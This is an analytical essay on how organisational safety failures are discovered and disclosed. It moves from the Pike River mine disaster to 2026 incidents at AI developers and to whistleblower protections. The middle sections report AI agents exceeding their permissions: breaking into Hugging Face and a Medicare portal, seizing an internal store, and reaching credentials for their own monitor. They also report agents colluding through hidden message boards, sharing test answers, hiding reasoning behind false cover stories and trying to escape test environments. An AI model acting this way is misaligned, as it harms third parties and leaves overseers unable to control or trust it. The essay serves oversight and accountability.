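In January 2010 Poynter asked for three months of the mine's accident register. The company emailed him 41 pages the same day, but he never found time to read them. He visited the mine on 2 November, three days after the roof fall. Ellis said they had discussed the fall, but the company did not formally report it and Poynter did not investigate. According to International Coal News, Poynter testified that nobody told him during that visit about methane around machinery, which an electrical report had recorded days earlier.

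Poynter had also told the company in April that its emergency exit, a 110-metre ladder up the ventilation shaft, was unsuitable. Miners probably could not have climbed it in an emergency. He asked again in August for a proper exit and in November received a plan that he found unsatisfactory, but the mine exploded before he took it further. The commission concluded that the department should have banned hydro mining until there was a usable second exit. That would also have given the company time to improve its ventilation. According to the *Commission's Report*, the inspectors were "visibly dismayed" when lawyers at the hearings showed them examples from the mine's own safety records.

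The directors knew even less. In July 2010 an insurance survey warned of the danger of a gas explosion, but neither the board nor its safety committee saw it. On 15 November White told the directors that gas was "more a nuisance and daily operational consideration" than a significant problem, according to the *Commission's Report*. The same day Peter Whittall, the chief executive, told the annual general meeting that hydro mining had encountered no significant issues. Dow later asked why the managers had not brought the mine's problems to the board, as International Coal News reported. The board was relying on the managers to pass on warnings, but they had stopped seeing the problems that way.

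### Which explanation fits

| What happened | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|
| The deputies' gas reports went unanalysed | Scattered information |
| The board never saw the insurance survey | Scattered information |
| Workers disabled gas sensors that kept stopping their machines | Normalised deviance |
| White described gas to the board as a nuisance | Normalised deviance |
| Hydro mining began before the fan was ready | Pressure to produce |
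| The inspectors assumed that the company obeyed the law | Turner's rigid beliefs |
| Managers treated the roof fall as damaged equipment | Turner's decoys |

When a lawyer asked White whether the bursts of methane had become "normalised", he hesitated to use the word but said they were happening "more frequently than would be desired", which is close to describing normalisation. But the commission noted that, while people often normalise or dismiss warning signs before a disaster, much of the information at Pike River sat in the files unassessed. The shuttle engineers had reviewed the damaged rings after flights and calculated how much more damage the rings could stand, whereas nobody at Pike River had calculated that 5% methane was acceptable.

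Structural secrecy also doesn't fit well, because Vaughan was writing about a space programme spread over many sites and contractors, while Pike River Coal had 174 employees. The information was scattered because the company had not given anyone the job of putting it together. Pressure to produce coal probably explains more than either of Vaughan's ideas, since it helps explain why the company started mining before it had a working fan or an engineer to oversee the ventilation.

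But the managers do not seem to have gambled deliberately. White said he had "never actually considered the possibility of the mine blowing up", and Barrett reported similar evidence from Neville Rockhouse, the safety manager. Witnesses in their position had good reason to deny foreseeing an explosion, but Rockhouse's youngest son worked in the mine and died there, so it is hard to believe that Rockhouse knew how great the danger was.

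Turner's concept of an incubation period fits the whole story well, but that may be only weak evidence for the concept. Almost any organisation has ignored complaints and broken rules, and they are called an incubation period only after a disaster.

### The objection from hindsight

The most serious objection to all these theories is that anyone who knows a mine exploded will find warnings in its files. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment of how likely it was. He gave people a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes was, based on the facts in the passage. People who did not know how the war had ended put a British victory at about 34%. When he told people that the British had won, they put it at about 57%. Groups that were told a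 different ending overestimated that one instead. People also considered the facts that pointed to the ending they had been told more relevant.

In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave inflated probabilities. He and Ruth Beyth also had students predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

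The Pike River royal commission was also exposed to hindsight bias. Its members knew that 29 men had died, and Fischhoff's results suggest that trying to set such knowledge aside does not help much. The commission's staff also went through the mine's records and sorted them by subject, so that all the methane readings appeared together. No manager had seen the readings arranged this way before the explosion.

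But hindsight alone does not seem to determine how reviewers judge the inspectors, because two sets of reviewers who knew that the mine had exploded still disagreed. Neil Gunningham and David Neal carried out the earlier review for the Department of Labour in 2011, working from the department's files without access to the mine's managers. They thought Poynter had handled the ignitions soundly and that the company had never resisted him. The commission, which had the mine's records and heard from its managers, concluded that the company had resisted and that the inspectors should have been much tougher.

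Inquiries can partly guard against hindsight by judging people against rules that existed at the time. For example, an inquiry can check whether a mine withdrew its workers at 2% methane without estimating the chance of an explosion. Inquiries can also rely on people who objected before anyone knew the outcome, as Bell, Wallace and Nishioka did, each with relevant expertise. But the commission knew which objections to look for, and the files of a mine that never exploded might well contain pessimistic emails too.

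### When most warnings are false

A manager who receives many warnings has a different problem, because most of them are false. Suppose that 1,000 warnings arrive, ten of them real, and that a check flags 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. It will flag nine real warnings and 99 false ones. A manager who ignored every flagged warning would be right 11 times out of 12, but would let nine disasters happen in addition to the one the check missed.

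An inquiry works backwards from one of the ten disasters. It finds the warning that came before and asks why nobody acted on it, but has no reason to call the people who raised the 99 false alarms as witnesses.

One way to deal with false alarms is to check again. A second check eliminates most of them if it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first check's errors.

| Checks passed | Real warnings left | False warnings left | Share that are real |
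|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| One | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Two | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Three | 7.3 | 1.0 | 88% |

After the first check, a manager has to investigate 12 warnings to find one that is real. That is easy to justify if each investigation takes an afternoon, but much harder if each one requires closing a mine for a week.

### Warnings that deserved an answer

Inquiries tend to focus on warnings that were repeated, specific, backed by more than one source and easy to check. They seldom criticise someone for ignoring a single vague worry. Linda Reynolds's warning about Harold Shipman was specific and easy to check. At Pike River, repeated reports gave the amount and location of the gas. Deputies, a visiting consultant and a sensor in the ventilation shaft all recorded the problem independently, so a fault in one detector could not explain it. Reading the reports would have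 taken a few hours.

Unlike most warnings, a methane reading measures the danger directly. When a detector correctly shows 5%, the air is explosive whether or not a spark follows, so the reading is not a false alarm just because the shift ends safely.

This is a good reply to the objection from hindsight, but one of its weaknesses is that repetition can reassure people. Pike River had 21 reports of methane at explosive levels in seven weeks, and anyone who knew about the early ones could see that no explosion had followed. If each episode had carried a 3% chance of an explosion, the chance of getting through all 21 without one would have been 0.97^21, or about 53%. A mine could therefore run an intolerable risk for weeks and still be more likely than not to avoid an explosion.

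A warning may be hard to act on even when it is easy to check. If White had read every report and taken them seriously, he would have had to stop hydro mining, on which the company had staked its future. People who expect to find problems they could not act on have a reason not to look, and a better filing system would not remove that reason.

The four features also come from cases that ended in disaster. Nobody knows how often a warning that was repeated, specific, corroborated and easy to check was not followed by one. To find out, researchers would need the records of similar mines that did not explode, and readers who did not know which mines had exploded. Public inquiries don't do this, since their task is to explain one disaster.

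Some correct warnings are specific but are not repeated or confirmed by others. A Boeing employee asked about the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor, for example, but a manager who waited for corroboration would have had no reason to act.

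## How safety failures at frontier AI developers have come to light

Customers can find a failure quickly when it is in a product they use. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Before the release, some of its testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's other checks looked good and it went ahead. Anyone with an account could see the failure, so outsiders could expose it without documents or a source inside the company.

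Most of the failures that came to light in 2026 were harder to see. They involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own by browsing the web, running programs and using other software. The agents usually misbehaved while a company was training or testing them, so there were no customers to complain.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find material that would help them pass. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff had been seeing signs of trouble since May.

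Agents started leaving messages for one another in an internal software store on 12 May. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and around that date an internal team saw both the messages and some of the forbidden internet use. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the store to exchange messages, and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store and it stopped working. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. The responders took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and warned the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

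OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The responders had linked the June alert to the message board, but in early July the leaders in charge of detecting incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. As with the gas readings at Pike River, the company had the information but nobody had put it together. The July repairs dealt with faulty software, but the larger problem was that agents were co-operating to get round their limits. The decision of 27 June is fairly excusable, because a test of hacking ability sets off alarms even when nothing is wrong. That excuse was much weaker by 5 July, when agents had taken control of a shared internal system.

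OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had switched some safeguards off for the test to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that block a model, but a company can still run software that alerts staff to what the model is doing. Even that might not be enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool. Executives who commit fraud are hard to catch partly because they control the checks, and an agent that can reach its own monitor may pose a similar problem.

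Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI staff investigated further after another alert on 19 July, about agents attacking the company's internal systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI without help. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

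Hugging Face discovered the break-in, and OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. How long this took depends on which failure is measured. OpenAI took nine days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and one more day to say so. Its staff noticed almost at once that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but the public heard nothing about this for 56 days. The longer period is more useful for studying self-regulation, because OpenAI had found the problem but not corrected it, which led to the break-in.

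### The German wiki

From May 2026, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, to exchange answers to their tests and ways of getting round the company's restrictions. The site's volunteer moderators were deleting the unwanted pages in June, but they did not publicly connect them with OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) therefore overstates the case in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* by writing that nobody noticed until late August.

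Two researchers linked the edits on the German wiki to OpenAI in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents when they found more than 15,000 edits. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses. Reuters reported their findings on 4 September in a story carried by CP24, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its role the next day, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026).

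When OpenAI first knew is harder to establish. The company did not say in its statement, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago" and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, which suggests late July or August. The researchers' evidence suggests an earlier date. The agents were active only in May and June, and they stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. If those visitors were employees who then shut the agents down, someone at OpenAI knew by about the end of June.

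Both accounts could be right. Employees may have stopped the agents without telling senior officials, just as the responders who knew about the message board in June had not made its importance clear to their leaders. The best estimate is therefore that OpenAI took one to two months to notice, and the public learned of it roughly two months after that. The visits are circumstantial evidence, though, and by a stricter standard we can conclude only that officials had known for some weeks.

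OpenAI gave two reasons for not reporting the incident. A spokesperson told Reuters that it was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so did not belong in a report on that breach. On 5 September the company added that it regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and that the industry had no "clear standard" for reporting such cases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It promised to write one. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer, as Nolan reports. The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI did not publish anything, but it is a poor reason for refusing to answer a direct question.

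Reuters also reported that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said the claims about its lawyers were false. The outside review of the breach, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was unlikely to find the wiki because it focused on about a week in July.

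After the story came out, other people started looking, and volunteers kept finding new sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they had found 12 more within five days. The researchers believed that these agents, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face, had permission to use the web, so a company that watched only for forbidden access might have missed them. Outsiders could find the agents because they had written on public pages, much as engineers could catch Volkswagen because its cars were on public roads.

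### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. The portal held no sensitive information about patients, and by late September investigators had no evidence that the agent had seen personal data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. A minister released them to parliament in November at a senator's request.

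| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
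| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces the breach | 97 |

The detection lag of 97 days consists of 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach and 43 more before it disclosed it. OpenAI told the agency 29 days after noticing. The company could have noticed the breach before 12 August, so these figures may slightly understate its delay in disclosing it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long and had sent its warning to a general mailbox (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI answered that it had learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing past records for misbehaviour by its models. Its security team said the review covered billions of training and test runs.

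Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) describes OpenAI as having waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, but by the company's account it did not know about the breach for most of that time. The review does not explain the 29 days after it found out. OpenAI may have needed some of them to check what the agent had done, but a government can start protecting a website as soon as it hears of a break-in, even without a full account.

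The choice of mailbox also mattered, because the address was for security tips from the public and staff checked it once a day. They saw OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived, shortly before a weekend, and began by checking whether the weakness was real. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. OpenAI could have telephoned a senior official, but its email did say that a model had read internal files, so the agency is partly responsible for the delay. The messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

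Services Australia did not notice the intrusion in the 83 days before OpenAI wrote to it, whereas Hugging Face announced its own breach within five days of the first compromise. Victims are therefore unreliable at discovering breaches, even on their own computers. OpenAI discovered the Services Australia intrusion by searching its old records, and without that search, nobody might have known about it.

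### What else the companies found

The same kind of search produced six more cases, which OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In these incidents, its models had hidden mistakes, sought credentials they should not have had, passed messages between supposedly separate training runs or put files on the public internet. The earliest was from October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI blamed its weak security controls and models that had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts told Fried and Sabin that basic controls would have prevented many such incidents.

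On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted in "unexpected ways" with several US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission and one with Census Bureau data (Ruskin, *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites*, 2026). *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agents had also tried to hack the Education Department's website. Former officials had warned the month before that agents might accidentally intrude on government systems. OpenAI did not know about the incidents when they happened, according to *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet during training and testing (SecurityWeek,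 *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). He admitted that the review had not gone as fast as the company would have liked.

Alongside the six incidents, OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing future ones. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then sort cases by how much investigation they need. OpenAI promises to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly ones that involve other organisations, will take longer. The Medicare breach would probably have been a complex case, so the new deadlines might not have shortened the 29 days. Like the old ten-day rule for Australian banks, the deadlines also don't cover the time before somebody notices an incident.

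Anthropic and Meta themselves disclosed similar incidents in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. Anthropic's announcement came shortly after OpenAI widened its own investigation to "broader activity from our models", as CTech reports, citing Reuters. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure either prompted the other two companies to search their records or made it riskier for them to say nothing.

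Outsiders found some cases too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions in its tests, some directed at real people (Cai, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). The institute ran the tests, so it could see what the agents did without relying on either company. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the foundation discovered this, not OpenAI.

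### Tens of thousands of incidents

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources and covers any step by a model that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. It includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave as well as real-world events. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused any harm.

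The number of tests companies run also makes a count this large less surprising. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released that week, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. The model had an unusually strong incentive to escape, because it could not complete its task otherwise. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs, and Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other developers conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more. Escape attempts should be rarer in ordinary tests, but those tests also count many other kinds of misbehaviour.

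The figure is still worrying. The sources said the incidents ranged in severity and were comparable to what OpenAI had disclosed, and that many were not yet public. If even one in a thousand were as serious as the Medicare breach, there would be dozens of cases that serious. The companies had already noticed the incidents they were reviewing, so any further delay in publishing the serious ones is a delay in disclosure.

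### How the delays divide

| Failure | Who first revealed it | Time to notice | Time to tell | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| Agents' earlier unauthorised internet access | OpenAI | almost none | 56 days | 56 days |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | probably 1 to 2 months | probably about 2 months | 3 to 4 months |
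| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 54 days | 43 days | 97 days |
| Earliest of the six incidents | OpenAI | unknown | unknown | about 11 months |

The table uses 21 July as the date of exposure for the break-in because that is when the public learned whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that it was involved. Using that earlier date would make the time to tell negative, which it is in none of the older cases. This is possible here only because the victim could detect the harm without knowing its cause.

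The table has no column for the time to accept because official findings were rare. OpenAI usually admitted an incident within a day of its exposure, or announced it first, much faster than the *News of the World* or Volkswagen. But a company's admission is not an independent finding, and the company chooses what to admit. In the Medicare case, the government's announcement both exposed the incident and gave the first official confirmation of it. Australia ordered an urgent review, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

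The developers found more of these incidents than anyone else, but most of their discoveries came after Hugging Face had announced its breach and OpenAI had started reviewing its records. The victim's announcement appears to have started much of what followed, which makes the developers' record weaker evidence for self-regulation. Several of the cases in this section come from OpenAI's review, so counting each as a separate success for internal detection would give the company too much credit.

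The review suggests that AI developers have an advantage over hospitals and newspapers. A developer can keep detailed records of what its agents did and search them months later, using software to read most of them. Ron Jones and his colleagues in Auckland had to search hundreds of patients' files by hand. If an AI company has kept its records, how long it takes to notice a failure may therefore depend largely on when somebody decides to look.

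### What so small and recent a sample cannot show

Most of the incidents with usable dates involve OpenAI, but this does not prove that its agents misbehaved more often than those of other developers. After the wiki story, volunteers were searching specifically for traces of OpenAI's agents, and the company was publishing the results of an unusually wide review. Similarly, National Australia Bank looked worse than Westpac because it reported many more small breaches. To compare developers, a researcher would need to know how many runs each one conducted, how much freedom its agents had and how thoroughly it had searched its records. The sample is also much too small to rank victims, researchers and staff by how many failures they expose.

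The lags look short beside the 21 years at National Women's Hospital or the more than 23 years for Harold Shipman, partly because the table covers only recent incidents. The oldest began in October 2025, so no lag measured by early December 2026 could be longer than about 14 months, and any failure that takes ten years to surface is still hidden.

In the earlier model, all failures begin on the same day, and each undiscovered failure has the same fixed chance of being found each day. Under those assumptions, little can be learned from the cases found in the first year.

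| True mean lag | Share discovered within a year | Mean lag of the discovered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98% | 2.8 months |
| 1 year | 63% | 5.0 months |
| 10 years | 10% | 5.9 months |

After one year, the observed lags in an industry that takes a year on average to expose its failures look almost the same as those in an industry that takes ten. The two industries differ in how many failures remain hidden, which nobody knows. Real incidents also begin throughout the year rather than all on one day, which makes the observed lags even shorter.

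The kinds of failure also differ. An agent that breaks into a website does so at a definite time, and it may leave traces on computers whose owner has good reason to complain. The harm in Auckland emerged only over years. An AI system that gradually damaged its users' judgment or health might be as hard to detect, and hardly any of the 2026 incidents were of this kind. GPT-4o's flattery comes closest, but users noticed it within days because it was so obvious.

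A lag of weeks can also matter more in AI than in surgery, because the technology changes quickly. OpenAI unveiled its Astra model in the first week of September 2026, just before Reuters exposed the German wiki and three weeks before Australians heard about the Medicare case. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own researchers had warned that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Customers deciding whether to trust the new model with their work did not yet know what the company's earlier agents had done in May and June.

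## AI company staff and the press as sources

Employees exposed more of the large American frauds than any other group, but no employee was the first to reveal any of the five AI incidents whose delays were compared above. Five cases are too few to show a real difference. If employees exposed AI failures at the same 17% rate as frauds, there would still be about a 39% chance (0.83^5) that they exposed none of the five. Two insiders did help with one of the five by telling Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks.

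Since 2024, AI company staff have told the public a great deal about what they fear will happen, but much less about what has already gone wrong.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. He refused, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox reported on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements that May. OpenAI then set up a hotline for anonymous concerns and said it was removing some of the harsher terms, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The company also told current and former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not cancel theirs, whatever they had signed, though the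 threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

The press played the same role here as it had in older industries. An insider objected, a reporter found out about the contracts, and the company changed them after the publicity. It helped that any reader could understand what was wrong with the contracts without knowing how an AI model works.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It said that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the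 signatories feared were not illegal.

They asked companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* presents as protection for whistleblowers and critics. Companies would stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Companies would also support open criticism, and would not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI's changes partly met the first two principles. The last is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed.

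When OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements, which mainly restrict opinions, it became safer for people leaving the company to call it reckless. They still could not safely publish a test result that supported the charge, because confidentiality agreements restrict facts. This difference probably explains much of what happened in 2026.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports.

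The first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI over safety in 2024. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, attributes the difference to the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan that was "clearly on track". Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, whereas nobody in charge at Bristol expressed similar agreement with Stephen Bolsin.

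In paddo's view, Hubinger's endorsement turned the resignation into a disclosure. It did show what senior staff believe, which is useful, but it did not reveal a failure. Coxon told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors but worried it would cut corners in future. He said he had worked there for only four months.

Coxon was therefore making a prediction, like the doctors who objected to Herbert Green's plan in Auckland before any patient had been harmed. Harry Bell, by contrast, reported methane ignitions at Pike River, and an inspector could ask the company whether they had happened. No inspector could check Coxon's main claim this way, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate.

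The warning still has some value, because if the feared failure is a loss of human control over AI, proof might come only when nobody can correct it. Coxon also made a claim that outsiders can check. He said that models detecting when someone is testing them was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

Sceptics suspect that such warnings are advertising, since they make the product seem all-powerful. Coxon had little reason to advertise for Anthropic, because he left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but accusing a company of recklessness is unlikely to raise its value.

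On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council. According to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), he said the leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing objectives their developers did not assign. By then the companies, their victims and outside researchers had disclosed evidence for this from the Hugging Face breach and the other incidents of the summer.

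### More than two dozen sources

Reporters can partly make up for the caution of individual employees by talking to many of them. *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

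In the article, several employees give their opinion that executives have lost touch with the risks. The article also includes the factual claim that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning, or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. This could be evidence of a safety failure, but the article does not identify the model, the test or the date, so readers cannot tell whether the sources were describing a few odd results or a regular pattern.

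So many sources make it unlikely that somebody invented the story, but they are weaker evidence for the details, because colleagues hear the same talk and two dozen people may be repeating a handful of observations. Nick Davies had a similar problem when reporting on phone hacking, and victims' lawyers partly solved it by obtaining documents. A reporter cannot run an unreleased model to see what it does, and no customers have used it.

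The companies' replies partly support the article. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, denied that the debates were taking place.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

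On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, Sinkewicz wrote in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

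OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. On 9 October it called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers dispute this. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive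 details from material before sharing it. He said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, includes Balesni's and Wang's explanations.

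These accounts are compatible on many points. Korbak says he talked to METR, and Wang says she opened the email. The two sides dispute whether the researchers stayed within the company's rules, and outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the rules and the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what staff pass on, even to an evaluator it invited. But Koch and his co-authors complained on 12 October that the company had repeated its accusation without giving further evidence. Their complaint is fair, although they help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral. The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies committed to working with an independent auditor or evaluator, so the company had good reason to explain exactly what its staff may say to one.

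The three researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about them have discouraged others from speaking freely. That could happen even if the statements are accurate, because a colleague who cannot tell which rule the three broke may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who maintained that his discussions with outsiders were normal practice at the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Jeff Morris made much the same point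 about the Commonwealth Bank.

### Who the law protects

Three sets of rules matter most to AI company staff. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The US federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a proposal.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, contractors, trainees, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
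| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | An AI-related violation of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system |
| To whom | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The employer or the competent authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act |
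| Going to the press | Not covered | Covered in limited circumstances | Not covered |

All three protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

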